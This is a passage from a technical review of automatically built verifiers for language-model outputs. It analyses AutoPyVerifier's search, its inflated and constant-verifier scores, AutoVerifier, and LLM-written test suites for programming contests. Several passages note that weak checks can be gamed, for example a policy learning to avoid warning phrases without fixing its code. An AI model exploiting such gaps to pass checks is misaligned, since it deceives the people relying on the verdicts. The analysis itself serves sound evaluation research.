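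$$\text{acq}(n) = \text{TaskScore}(n) + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t(n)}} - \beta\,|V(n)| + \gamma\,\text{Feasible}(n)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight and has nothing to do with SPADE's coverage target. The terms work like this:

- The task score is the F1 between the set's verdicts and the labels. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka do not specify which F1, but some of their scores coincide with the macro F1 of a constant verifier, so macro F1 is the likely reading.
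- The square root is an exploration bonus for sets that the search has neglected. $T$ is the number of expansions so far and $t(n)$ the number of times the search has expanded this set.
- $|V(n)|$ is the number of functions in the set, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each.
- Feasible$(n)$ is 1 if the TPR and the TNR both exceed 50%, and otherwise 0. A constant verifier always gets 0.

The weights matter a great deal because F1 only ranges from 0 to 1. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for each. After 20 expansions, the square root is about 1.74 for a set the search has never expanded and 1.23 for one it has expanded once. At $\alpha = 1$, that gap of 0.51 outweighs most differences in F1, so the search mostly moves on to new sets. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap is 0.05 and the search stays close to the best sets found so far. At $\beta = 1$, one extra function lowers a set's score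 by as much as the whole range of F1.

The penalty depends on the number of functions, not their length, so a model can avoid it by packing many rules into one function. One of the best learned sets contains a single function with 32 numbered rules.

The published software uses a different feasibility rule from the paper. According to its documentation, the software sets thresholds for the precision of acceptances and of rejections, using cautious lower estimates of both. The two rules can disagree when valid outputs are rare, because a verifier can then meet the paper's rule and have low precision.

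Expanding a set takes two LLM calls. The first goes to a critic, which receives the code, summary statistics, and ten randomly chosen false positives and ten randomly chosen false negatives. It treats false positives as evidence of loopholes and false negatives as evidence of over-restrictions. It also looks for redundant checks and missing context fields, then lists suggested edits. The second call goes to a modifier, which receives the same code and errors, plus the critic's diagnosis, and writes up to three revised sets. It can add, remove or rewrite checks, request other context fields, or change the aggregation rule. It is instructed to prefer improving a weak check to adding another. The system then runs each revised set on the whole development set and adds it to the graph.

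When the search ends, AutoPyVerifier ranks all the sets it has tried by task score and uses size only to separate sets with comparable scores. The exploration bonus, size penalty and feasibility term guide the search but don't directly affect this final ranking.

### One round on ten outputs

Suppose the development set contains ten answers to quadratic equations, four of them valid. Three of the valid answers give two roots each, and the fourth gives 2, the only root of $x^2 - 4x + 4 = 0$. Of the six invalid answers, two give only one of the equation's two roots and four include a number that is not a root.

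The modifier has just produced two sets of checks from the same parent. Set A has one check, which substitutes every stated root into the equation and passes if they all solve it. Set B has that check and another that requires the answer to state two different roots.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 4 | 3 |
| False positives | 2 | 0 |
| True negatives | 4 | 6 |
| False negatives | 0 | 1 |
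| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Macro F1 minus 0.1 per function | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The second check catches the two incomplete answers but also rejects the valid answer with a single root. Both sets are feasible. A has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 67%, while B has a TPR of 75% and a TNR of 100%. The search has expanded neither, so they receive the same bonuses. With a size penalty of 0.1, A ranks ahead of B by 0.01, so the search expands A first.

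The critic now receives A's two false positives and no false negatives. It should identify that A accepts incomplete answers. A good modifier would add a check that the answer states as many roots as the equation has distinct roots, and the program would then classify all ten outputs correctly. A poor modifier would repeat B's second check. If the search stopped before this expansion, it would return B, which has the higher task score (0.89), because the size penalty no longer applies when choosing the final program.

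The order depends on A and B being siblings. If the modifier had made B by expanding A, A would have been expanded once and B not at all. Even with $\alpha$ at 0.1, B's exploration bonus would be at least 0.024 larger, enough to put B first.

### Scores before and after the search

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested the method on GPT-4.1 outputs from four benchmarks: 60 from AIME, a mathematics competition; 182 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems; 240 from ComplexFuncBench, which requires several dependent function calls, for example to plan a trip; and 300 from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer. Each benchmark's own evaluator supplied the labels. Each run used one of five models for every role, including writer, critic and modifier, and consisted of 20 expansions. The table gives F1 for the initial set of functions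 and the final set, which never had more than six.

| Writer | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 → 80.1 | 47.4 → 79.6 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 28.5 → 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.6 → 73.8 | 43.7 → 56.8 | 27.7 → 62.4 | 25.7 → 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 → 62.5 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 55.6 → 96.4 | 29.4 → 81.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 38.8 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 49.9 | 47.9 → 84.9 | 41.1 → 51.7 |
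| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8 → 73.1 | 37.8 → 37.8 | 27.7 → 54.0 | 39.5 → 59.1 |

The average rises from 39 to 64, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 on LiveCodeBench does not improve. The initial sets were poor, so a developer who asks a model for a verifier once and uses the result should expect little from it. The ranking of the models is less clear, because GPT-5.4 did best on AIME and LiveCodeBench, but its final set on IFBench scored well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

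The final scores are probably too high, though, because they come from the same outputs that guided the search. Three values for each of three weights make 27 configurations, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report the best one for each writer and benchmark. With 20 expansions per configuration and up to three revised sets from each expansion, the best result is chosen from up to about 1,600 candidates scored on one development set. They describe no held-out split. If 1,600 verifiers judged 60 outputs at random, the best of them would typically be right on about 43, an accuracy of 72%. Real candidates are variations on a few ideas, so chance would raise the best score by less than this, and by less still on the 300 outputs from IFBench. But the critic and modifier see actual errors from the development set, so they can write rules that fit individual outputs.

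In a second test, which gives better evidence, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the same initial and final sets, without further search, to answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Writer | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1 → 74.8 | 43.9 → 78.7 | 49.7 → 49.7 | 25.1 → 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.1 → 73.3 | 47.7 → 53.9 | 49.7 → 46.1 | 22.4 → 41.5 |
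| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 → 77.3 | 41.2 → 58.8 | 23.7 → 74.3 | 25.1 → 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41.2 → 91.6 | 41.2 → 58.8 | 49.7 → 55.3 | 33.5 → 41.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.1 → 53.3 | 41.2 → 41.2 | 49.7 → 49.7 | 41.5 → 63.1 |

The search helped in 16 of the 20 cases, and the average rose from 42 to 60. These outputs played no part in the search, so lucky selection cannot explain the gain. On three of the benchmarks, the average gain is close to that on the original outputs: 22 points versus 24 on AIME, 15 versus 17 on LiveCodeBench, and 23 versus 22 on IFBench.

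ComplexFuncBench is the exception, with an average gain of 11 points instead of 39. GPT-5.4's final set scores 85.1 on GPT-4.1's outputs but 49.7 on Gemini's, no better than its initial set. GPT-5.4 mini's final set scores lower than its initial set. Four of the five initial sets also score 49.7, which is typical of a verifier that gives nearly every output the same verdict when almost all the labels are the same. One plausible explanation is that the search learned how GPT-4.1 fails at function calls, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fails in other ways.

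The transfer test is also limited because it uses new outputs for the same tasks, so a check that fits the wording of particular problems would still work. F1 scores are not comparable between the two tables because F1 depends on the share of valid outputs. The AIME set from Gemini 3.1 Flash scores 51.5 on the GPT-4.1 outputs it learned from and 91.6 on the new Gemini outputs, but it is unlikely to be more accurate at checking Gemini's mathematics.

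Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also fitted a linear regression to the runs to see which weights in the acquisition formula led to better final scores. On AIME, a larger exploration bonus helped fairly consistently, and a stronger size penalty often helped too. On LiveCodeBench, larger sets more often did better. On the other two benchmarks, the same weight could help one writer and hurt another. They reasonably conclude that each task needs its own tuning, but tuning without held-out data adds to the problem of selecting on the development set.

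### What kinds of check survive, and whether they help a model

To see how the search had changed the code, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had GPT-5.4 sort every function from the initial and final sets into seven categories. The share of functions that only check whether some content is present went down; these look for things such as a required name or argument. Checks of internal consistency, such as whether the answer agrees with the explanation, became more common, as did heuristics that try to assess whether the content is right. Checks of format and structure, already the largest category before the search, also grew.

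Pezeshkpour and Hruschka interpret this as a move from shallow checks towards deeper ones. The growth in format checks doesn't fit that interpretation well, unless format predicts validity on these benchmarks. Small shifts are also weak evidence, because there are at most 120 final functions (20 sets of up to six) and GPT-5.4 put about one function in ten into the wrong category. The categories describe what each function is meant to check, not whether it does so successfully.

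Their last experiment used the checks as feedback. For each benchmark, they gave GPT-4.1 the best final set of checks as tools and told it to call at least one on a draft before giving its final answer.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 36.7% | 43.3% | 4 of 60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.0% | 42.9% | 7 of 182 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 61.7% | 63.3% | 4 of 240 |
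| IFBench | 34.7% | 51.7% | 51 of 300 |

Only the gain on IFBench is clearly larger than chance could produce. It also makes sense, because code can check many of IFBench's instructions exactly, such as a word count, and a failed check shows the model what to fix. The verifier had its highest F1, 96.4, on ComplexFuncBench, but the gain there was the smallest, so predicting accurately whether an answer is valid evidently doesn't ensure that a verifier will help a model correct it.

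Even the IFBench result is hard to interpret, for two reasons. The checks came from labelled answers to the same tasks, so the experiment does not show how much they would help on new ones. The model is also told to test a draft, which gives it a second chance at its answer, so some of the gain may come from revision alone. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did not test whether the model improves when it revises a draft without the tools, or with tools that return uninformative verdicts.

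### Abstaining, and testing on separate benchmarks

The later *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) avoids several of these problems by giving code a smaller role. It addresses the narrower task of deciding whether an answer matches a known reference answer. This can still be hard, because the decision may depend on the question. For example, $1 + 3.14$ matches $1 + \pi$ only if the question does not require an exact value. The method starts with an LLM judge and adds small code modules for cases that the judge keeps getting wrong. Each module can answer "correct" or "incorrect", or abstain, and the judge decides if all modules abstain.

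AutoVerifier builds its modules from 5,000 labelled examples. It groups recurring errors and writes each pattern as a rule, with supporting examples and near-miss counterexamples, then turns the rule into code if the rule is precise enough. It accepts a module only if the module introduces no new errors on the 5,000 examples. AutoPyVerifier has no such requirement and will reject one valid output to get rid of two invalid ones, as set B does. B's second check would fail AutoVerifier's requirement because of the equation with one root, but a version that abstained on such equations could pass.

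Zhao and colleagues then froze the whole verifier and tested it on four separate answer-checking benchmarks. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, averaged 91.29% accuracy with the improved prompt alone and 93.05% with the code modules added. This 1.76-point gain is far smaller than those AutoPyVerifier reports, but accuracy was already high, and the modules removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. The gain ranged from 0.55 points on VerifyBench to 3.12 on SCI-VerifyBench, a set of scientific questions where units and notation make checking harder. The modules also reduced calls to the judge by 32%.

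## Code inspection: what the learned verifiers check and what their scores show

The F1 scores in the previous section measure how often AutoPyVerifier's programs agree with the labels, but only the code shows why they agree. For each benchmark, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka print two programs by the writer model that scored highest on it, one from early in the search and one selected at the end. GPT-5.4 wrote the programs for AIME and LiveCodeBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those for ComplexFuncBench and IFBench.

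### The four best programs

The best AIME program requires an output to pass three checks. One compares the final answer with a context field called `reference_answer`, allowing a numerical difference of up to a millionth. Another fails outputs that state two different final answers. The last checks for signs of a stuck solution, such as five or more uses of the phrase "already tried".

It is unclear where the field's value comes from. If the field held the official answer, the comparison would more or less settle the question. According to the documentation by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, each development example has an identifier, a query, an output, a label and optional metadata, with no field for a correct answer. A developer could put the answer in the metadata, but the prompt for the extractor, the LLM call that fills in the context fields, contains only the task description, the query,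 the output and details of the fields and checks. Unless the software adds the metadata separately, the extractor must leave the field empty or supply an answer itself. The field can't have been empty every time, because the check fails on an empty field and the program would then have rejected all 60 outputs.

The program's score of 80.1 is further evidence about where `reference_answer` came from. If the score is a macro F1 and 22 of the 60 answers were valid, only one set of counts fits: the program accepted 16 of the 22 valid answers and 5 of the 38 invalid ones. All five wrongly accepted answers must have matched `reference_answer`. That should hardly ever happen if the field held official answers, although the program may have misread an answer or the official marking may have rejected one for its format. More likely, GPT-5.4 worked out the reference itself and sometimes got it wrong,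 or copied the answer it was supposed to check. The verdict would then depend mainly on a language model solving the problem, and the Python code would only compare two answers.

Three of the checks in the LiveCodeBench program are compulsory: the output must contain code, the code must look like complete Python, and it must have the class, function or input and output that the task calls for. Code that fails these checks will rarely solve the task, but passing them doesn't show that the algorithm is correct. Another check fails code that contains "probably", "maybe" or "let's try". These phrases are a reasonable warning sign because a model may well leave them in comments when it is stuck, but deleting such a comment would change the result of the check without changing what the code does.

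The remaining check looks for counts of sample tests passed. It fails the code if any test failed and passes it by default if there are no counts. Under the instructions, the verifier may not run code, and a language-model extractor can only predict the test results. So the counts either came from the development data or were predicted by GPT-5.4. The program scored 79.6 on GPT-4.1's code and 78.7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. If it had relied on GPT-4.1's wording, its score would probably have dropped by more than 0.9 points, so the counts, real or predicted, are the more likely source of its accuracy.

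For ComplexFuncBench, the program looks for keywords in the user's request and requires a successful call to the function that a fixed table lists for them. One entry works like this:

```
if any(k in request for k in ["taxi", "cab", "ride"]):
    require_successful_call("Search_Taxi")
```

The code looks for the letters "cab" anywhere in the request, so it mistakes a request for a particular cabin class on a flight for a taxi request. If `Search_Taxi` is available, an agent that correctly doesn't call it will fail. The code also doesn't check the arguments of a call, so an agent that searches for flights on the wrong date passes. Yin and colleagues found a similar problem in a shop verifier, which rejected all nine valid cases because its list of office items omitted headphones.

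Other checks fail an agent that ends by asking for more information, reports a technical issue, or gives its final answer immediately after a function returns an error. Little of this tests whether the user got the right result. Yet the program scored 96.4, with only eight wrong verdicts on 240 outputs. Evidently GPT-4.1's failures on this benchmark nearly always involved a missing call or an agent that gave up.

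IFBench is the easiest benchmark to check with code, because its labels come from Python functions. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, paired each of its 58 kinds of constraint with a function that tests whether a response obeys it. A program could therefore match every label. The best learned program has 32 rules, which identify a constraint by its wording in the prompt and then test the response.

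Many of the rules copy IFBench's templates almost word for word. One applies only if the prompt contains "No two consecutive words can share the same first letter", so the same request in other words would not trigger it. Some kinds of constraint, such as the demand for ten palindromes, have no rule. Another rule fails bullet points that begin in bold because, according to a comment in the code, the official parser is strict about them. A user who asked for bullet points would probably be happy with bold ones, so this rule matches the labels rather than the objective.

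At least one change is a real repair. Judging by another comment, an earlier version read "yes/no/maybe" as a single option and so rejected the answer "yes". The final version splits the options correctly, which would help on any task with options written this way.

The checks fall into three kinds. Direct tests examine part of the goal itself. Correlate checks look for something that tends to accompany success or failure. Benchmark-specific rules depend on the wording, functions or grader of one benchmark.

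| Kind | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test | Official AIME answer, if the field holds it; sample tests, if someone ran them; IFBench word counts | May cover only part of the goal |
| Correlate | "Probably" in a comment; repeated "already tried"; a request for clarification | Another model may fail differently, and a policy can learn to avoid the sign |
| Benchmark-specific rule | Keywords mapped to travel functions; IFBench's template wording; bold bullets | Has no value, or does harm, on other tasks |

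Some checks belong to two kinds. IFBench's rules test constraints directly but recognise them in a benchmark-specific way. In the learned programs, a check can also have a semantic purpose, such as detecting a refusal, and still consist of a list of phrases. This complicates Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's claim that the search moves towards more semantic checks.

### Scores that need no information

A verifier that gives every output the same verdict still has a macro F1 well above zero. If a share $p$ of the outputs is valid, rejecting everything gives $(1-p)/(2-p)$ and accepting everything gives $p/(1+p)$. The figures below are calculated from GPT-4.1's reported accuracy on each benchmark and do not appear in the paper.

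| Benchmark | Valid outputs | Macro F1, rejecting everything | Macro F1, accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 22 of 60 | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 71 of 182 | 37.9 | 28.1 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 148 of 240 | 27.7 | 38.1 |
| IFBench | 104 of 300 | 39.5 | 25.7 |

Of the 40 scores Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report on GPT-4.1's outputs, eight match one of these figures exactly and three more, all on LiveCodeBench, are within 0.1. The reported F1 is therefore almost certainly macro-averaged, because a program that rejects everything would score 0, not 38.8 or 39.5, if F1 were computed on the accept class alone.

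Nine of the eleven matches are starting scores, so nearly half of the 20 first drafts may have been constant verifiers. The other two are the final scores of GPT-5.4 mini's program for IFBench and Claude Haiku 4.5's program for LiveCodeBench. The IFBench program went from 25.7, the score for accepting everything, to 39.5, the score for rejecting everything. The table lists this as a gain of 13.8 points, but normalised balanced accuracy would be 0 before and after. The LiveCodeBench program started and finished at 37.8. The search can return a constant verifier because its final ranking ignores the feasibility condition.

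A score that matches a constant verifier's is strong evidence that a program is constant, but it isn't proof. On AIME, a program that accepted 6 of the 22 valid answers and 19 of the 38 invalid ones would also score 38.8, and it would be worse than chance rather than constant.

The transfer test applied the same programs to answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This allows a partial check, because a program that rejects everything should normally still do so when another model writes the answers. The three matching scores on LiveCodeBench all become 41.2, and the two on ComplexFuncBench both become 49.7. On IFBench, GPT-5.4 mini's two programs score 22.4 and 41.5. If about 29% of Gemini's outputs were valid, accepting everything would score within 0.1 of the first figure, and rejecting everything would score within 0.1 of the second. Claude Haiku 4.5's first IFBench program, which also appeared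 to reject everything, scores 41.5 as well.

The AIME scores don't fit this pattern. Three first drafts all score 38.8 on GPT-4.1's answers but 50.1, 41.2 and 34.1 on Gemini's, so at most one of them can have rejected everything both times. The others may have rejected all of GPT-4.1's answers because of some feature that Gemini's answers lack, or the matching scores may be a coincidence. The evidence for constant verifiers is therefore good for eight of the eleven scores and weaker for these three.

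The same reasoning changes how to interpret the ComplexFuncBench results in the transfer test. If rejecting everything scores 49.7 there, about 99% of Gemini's outputs must have been invalid. GPT-5.4's final program, whose score fell from 85.1 to 49.7, may have rejected all of them, which would be correct about 99% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 74.3 would depend on how its program treated the few valid outputs. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether the programs for this benchmark transfer.

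A constant verifier is also a weak baseline. A program that tossed a coin for each case would have a macro F1 of about 49 on all four benchmarks. The 20 first drafts average 39, and even among the final programs, four score below 50 and three more score between 51 and 54. A program with a low score can still provide some useful information. For example, GPT-5.4's 42.6 on IFBench is what a program would score if it accepted three valid outputs and rejected everything else. Such a program would be a precise filter, but it would reject 101 of the 104 valid outputs. Publishing the TPR and TNR alongside F1 would remove the ambiguity.

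The other 13 final scores run from 56.8 to 96.4, and neither a constant verifier nor a typical run of coin tosses explains the high ones. On ComplexFuncBench, three writers reached 84.9 or more. The best programs on the other benchmarks scored between 79.6 and 81.5. The largest reported gain, GPT-5.4's 55 points on ComplexFuncBench, starts from 30.1, which is close to the score for rejecting everything. The gain would still be a large 36 points if measured from the coin-toss score. These programs clearly capture something about the development outputs, but the scores don't show how much of it applies to other tasks.

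### Many candidates, few tasks

Each final program is the best of up to about 1,600 candidates. If every candidate had guessed by coin toss, the best would typically reach the 72% accuracy on AIME given in the previous section. Chance inflates the best score less on the larger benchmarks, where the same calculation gives 62% on LiveCodeBench, 61% on ComplexFuncBench and 60% on IFBench, with macro F1 about a point lower in each case.

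The top scores on the three larger benchmarks are far above these levels. The AIME results are less convincing, because GPT-5.4 mini (73.8) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (73.1) score only slightly above what blind selection could produce.

The writer is also shown its own errors on the development set, up to 400 in one run, counting repeats, although AIME has only 60 outputs in total. This can lead to rules that fit a single example. In the early LiveCodeBench program, a check for slow algorithms fails any code that includes the text `for last_diff in dp[j]`. The rule almost certainly comes from one failed solution among the labelled examples given to GPT-5.4, since nobody would write it as a general test of efficiency. The final program no longer contains the check, so the search can remove such rules, but scoring programs on the development set does little to favour their removal.

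Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe no held-out tasks, and their documented command takes a single labelled file and lists no option to reserve part of it for testing. The transfer test uses the same tasks, so every IFBench prompt in it contains the wording that the rules were written to recognise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's program scored 81.5 on GPT-4.1's responses and 79.5 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. These scores are good evidence that the program tests the constraints in those prompts properly whichever model writes the response, but they don't show whether it would recognise new constraints.

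A proper held-out test would split the data by task before the search begins, keeping all outputs for a task in the same part. The whole procedure, including the choice among the 27 hyperparameter settings, would use one part, and the chosen program would run once on the other. This would give a fair estimate of the program's score on new tasks of the same kind, because neither lucky selection nor memorised details could raise it. It would also show which rules never apply outside the development set.

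For some uses the split should be stricter. A random split of IFBench would put the same templates on both sides, with only the keywords and numbers changed. Holding out whole kinds of constraint would test whether the verifier can handle unfamiliar instructions, and a program made of fixed patterns would probably do badly. Pyatkin and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in language models. Many models scored above 80% on the older benchmark IFEval, which has 25 kinds of constraint, while leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on the 58 new kinds in IFBench. Even familiar constraints became harder when their numbers came from a range not used in training. These results are for models, not verifier programs, but they show how much the choice of held-out data can affect scores.

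Zhao and colleagues come much closer to this standard with AutoVerifier. They compared its construction examples with the 8,295 test cases and found no shared questions, but they did find 84 close matches between pairs of question and reference answer, which they attribute to shared templates. With this many cases, they could also measure small effects. The code modules' gain of 3.12 points on SCI-VerifyBench has a 95% confidence interval from 2.44 to 3.80.

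AIME's 60 outputs are too few for such a test. Half of them would contain about 11 valid answers, and if a verifier accepted 8 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR would run from about 43% to 90%. Cross-validation, which repeats the search several times with a different group of tasks held out each time, would use all 60 outputs for testing. But that would still provide only 22 valid answers, and each repeat would add the compute of another search. It would be better to collect answers to more problems.

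## Programming contests: tests refined against large pools of solutions

The AIME experiment in the previous section had only 60 labelled outputs, whereas programming contests provide millions. To solve a contest problem, a program must give a correct output for every valid input, within limits on time and memory. People submit programs to sites such as Codeforces, which run each one on a set of tests and publish a verdict. Most of this research builds on the CodeContests dataset, which contains tens of millions of submissions with their verdicts.

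Contest sites rarely publish their tests, so researchers have to create their own, and language models now write most of them. The test suite is a verifier that accepts a program only if it passes every test. Because the submissions are already labeled, researchers can score the suite as a classifier by its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR).

The target objective is unusually clear in programming contests, but correctness labels only approximate it. Codeforces lets contestants "hack" each other's programs by finding inputs that break them, and *Codehacks* (2025) collects hacks that exposed errors the site's standard tests had missed. A submission labelled correct may therefore contain a bug that nobody has found.

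### Generators, validators and checkers

A suite typically relies on three programs, all of which a language model can write:

- An input generator produces inputs, with their size and structure set by command-line arguments. A model can't type out a graph with a million nodes, but it can write a program that does.
- An input validator checks that an input obeys the problem's constraints, for example that a list has at most 100,000 numbers.
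- An output checker decides whether an output is correct for a given input.

Running a known-correct solution on each input gives the expected output, so the model that writes the tests doesn't have to solve the problem. For many problems, the checker can compare a submission's output with the expected output, but this fails when a problem has several right answers.

Suppose a problem lists some jobs, states which must come before which, and asks for any order that respects these rules. If A and B must both precede C, then ABC and BAC are both correct. With $n$ jobs there can be as many as $n!$ correct orders, too many to store. If the known-correct solution prints ABC and the suite compares text, it will reject BAC. A proper checker tests the property that the problem asks for:

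```
def check(jobs, rules, answer):
    place = {job: i for i, job in enumerate(answer)}
    return (sorted(answer) == sorted(jobs)
            and all(place[a] < place[b] for a, b in rules))
```

Inputs that are too few or too simple let wrong programs pass. If the validator misses a constraint, the suite may contain inputs that the problem forbids, which can crash a correct program. A checker that is too strict rejects correct answers that are written in an unexpected form.

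### Mutated tests and what they got wrong

CodeContests began as training data for AlphaCode, an early system for contest programming. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) added tests by mutating existing inputs, then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and checked that all gave the same output. It also dropped problems with too few tests from the validation and test sets. Together these steps cut the estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

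The 4% leaves out programs that use a correct algorithm but are too slow. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *HARDTESTGEN* that nearly half of the programs that pass CodeContests's tests are too inefficient to pass human-written ones.

The tests also rejected correct solutions. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the solutions listed as correct for the 122 problems in the test set that had Python solutions. On 35 of the problems, at least one of these solutions failed. Some of the 35 had several right answers and no checker. In others, a mutation had produced a forbidden input, such as zero where the input must be a positive integer. Agreement among 30 solutions is a weak safeguard against forbidden inputs, because all 30 may happen to handle one the same way while another correct solution handles it differently.

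The problem was much worse in the dataset as a whole. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used validators to check the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% obeyed the constraints. Of the 10,166 problems scored, more than 4,000 had test suites with a TPR of at most 10% and a TNR of at least 90%. These suites rejected nearly everything, so their normalised balanced accuracy was within 10 points of a constant verifier's. A policy trained on them would rarely earn a reward, even for correct programs.

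### HardTests and CodeContests+

He et al. used GPT-4o to build HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 problems with new tests, for about $0.23 per problem. The model writes ten small inputs directly and writes generators for the rest. Some generators draw random inputs within the allowed ranges. If a problem has only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, the model writes a separate generator for each answer, since random inputs might nearly always lead to the same one. For the "hacking" inputs, the model first describes flawed programs someone might write, such as a brute-force search, and then writes generators for inputs that would make them fail.

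Up to eight human-written solutions then run on all the inputs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, their shared outputs become the expected ones. About a quarter of the problems also needed a special checker.

He and colleagues tested the suites on programs not used to build them, with labels from official tests or the contest sites. The comparison includes TACO, an earlier dataset whose test inputs came directly from a language model. Each cell gives precision, then recall (TPR), averaged over four difficulty levels.

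| Author of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2 / 78.9 | 61.8 / 89.6 | 81.5 / 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| Humans | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

HardTests has the best recall throughout and the best precision on model-written programs, but TACO is slightly more precise on human ones. He et al. attribute this pattern to slow programs, which made up 30% of the models' wrong programs and 15% of the humans'. The hacking inputs matter most for such programs. On the 7B model's attempts at problems of the second difficulty level, these inputs raised precision from 53% to 95% and lowered recall by only one point. A suite's results on human submissions are therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge a model's programs.

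In CodeContests+, one agent writes a generator and about 20 commands for running it, and another writes a validator that checks the generated inputs. If an input breaks a constraint, the validator reports which one, and the first agent revises its generator. The system tests the validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which it must accept. As with known-correct solutions, this only exposes a validator that is too strict, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to catch one that misses a constraint.

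The evaluation used 1.72 million submissions that had played no part in building the tests. With about as many tests per problem as CodeContests, the new dataset had almost twice as many problems on which the true positive and true negative rates both reached 90%. With a quarter as many tests, it still had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests. In reinforcement learning with a 32B model, replacing the old tests with the new ones produced small gains on LiveCodeBench, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

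### CodeContests-O: rewriting the tests after each round of errors

In *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 writes the tests and then receives feedback on which submissions they misjudge. The two methods above don't provide this feedback. For each problem, the system has the description, a reference solution, a few public tests, and on average 309 correct and 594 incorrect submissions.

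In the first step, the model reads the problem, summarises the constraints and lists mistakes that contestants are likely to make. It edits the existing generator from CodeContests+ by replacing short passages of code, then writes a list of commands that should each produce one difficult input. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs, and the model also writes a checker.

The system then runs the pool of submissions on the tests and reports which correct submissions failed, which incorrect submissions passed, and any errors from running the generator or the reference solution. The model diagnoses the causes, then replaces commands that break the reference solution or reject correct submissions, adds commands aimed at the incorrect submissions that passed, and edits the generator and checker if necessary. The process repeats with the new tests until TPR reaches 95% and TNR reaches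 90%, or for at most three rounds. AutoPyVerifier's critic also receives the verifier's wrong verdicts, but here the model rewrites the test inputs as well as the checks.

Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a list of 1 to 1,000 integers, and one submission starts its search from 0. It is wrong only if every number is negative. If the generator draws only positive numbers, this submission passes and appears in the report as a false positive. The model could then add an option for the range and a command such as `./gen --n 5 --low -9 --high -1`. If another command produced an empty list, which the problem doesn't allow, correct submissions might crash and appear as false negatives, and the model should remove that command.

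Cai and colleagues scored their suite and several earlier ones on the whole pool of about 11 million submissions. The labels 1x, 3x and 5x show how many times CodeContests+ runs each generator command, with a new random seed each time. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Suite | TPR | TNR | Normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2 | 81.5 | 66.7 |
| CodeContests+ 1x | 85.7 | 86.0 | 71.7 |
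| CodeContests+ 3x | 85.1 | 88.8 | 73.9 |
| CodeContests+ 5x | 83.8 | 89.4 | 73.2 |
| HardTests | 68.1 | 89.2 | 57.2 |
| CodeContests-O, before feedback | 86.0 | 89.4 | 75.5 |
| After round 1 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 78.8 |
| After round 2 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 79.7 |
| After round 3 | 89.4 | 90.9 | 80.3 |

Extra tests can only turn acceptances into rejections, so TNR rises and TPR falls from CodeContests+ 1x to 5x. CodeContests-O improved both rates, so the feedback must have led the model to remove or correct bad tests or to fix checkers. Nearly all of the gain in TPR came in the first round. The final suite has about 40 tests per problem, versus 97 in CodeContests+ 5x.

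The whole loop added 4.8 points of normalised balanced accuracy, a useful but modest gain. The final test suite still accepts about 9% of incorrect submissions and rejects 11% of correct ones.

### CodeHacker: attacking individual submissions

Writing a test that makes one particular program fail is harder than writing generally difficult tests. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this skill with 500 problems and 100,000 incorrect human submissions. GPT-4.1 scored 36.5% and Qwen3-32B scored 43.8%, both far below human experts. On programs whose only fault was exceeding the time limit, both models scored about 21%.

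*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an LLM agent tools for finding inputs that make a target program fail. The agent can read the program, run it on small inputs to test a suspicion, and calculate whether a value will overflow or a loop will take too long. It then writes a generator that produces the full-sized input. An attack counts only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it and the target fails. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of its targets, but only 24% with its reasoning mode turned off.

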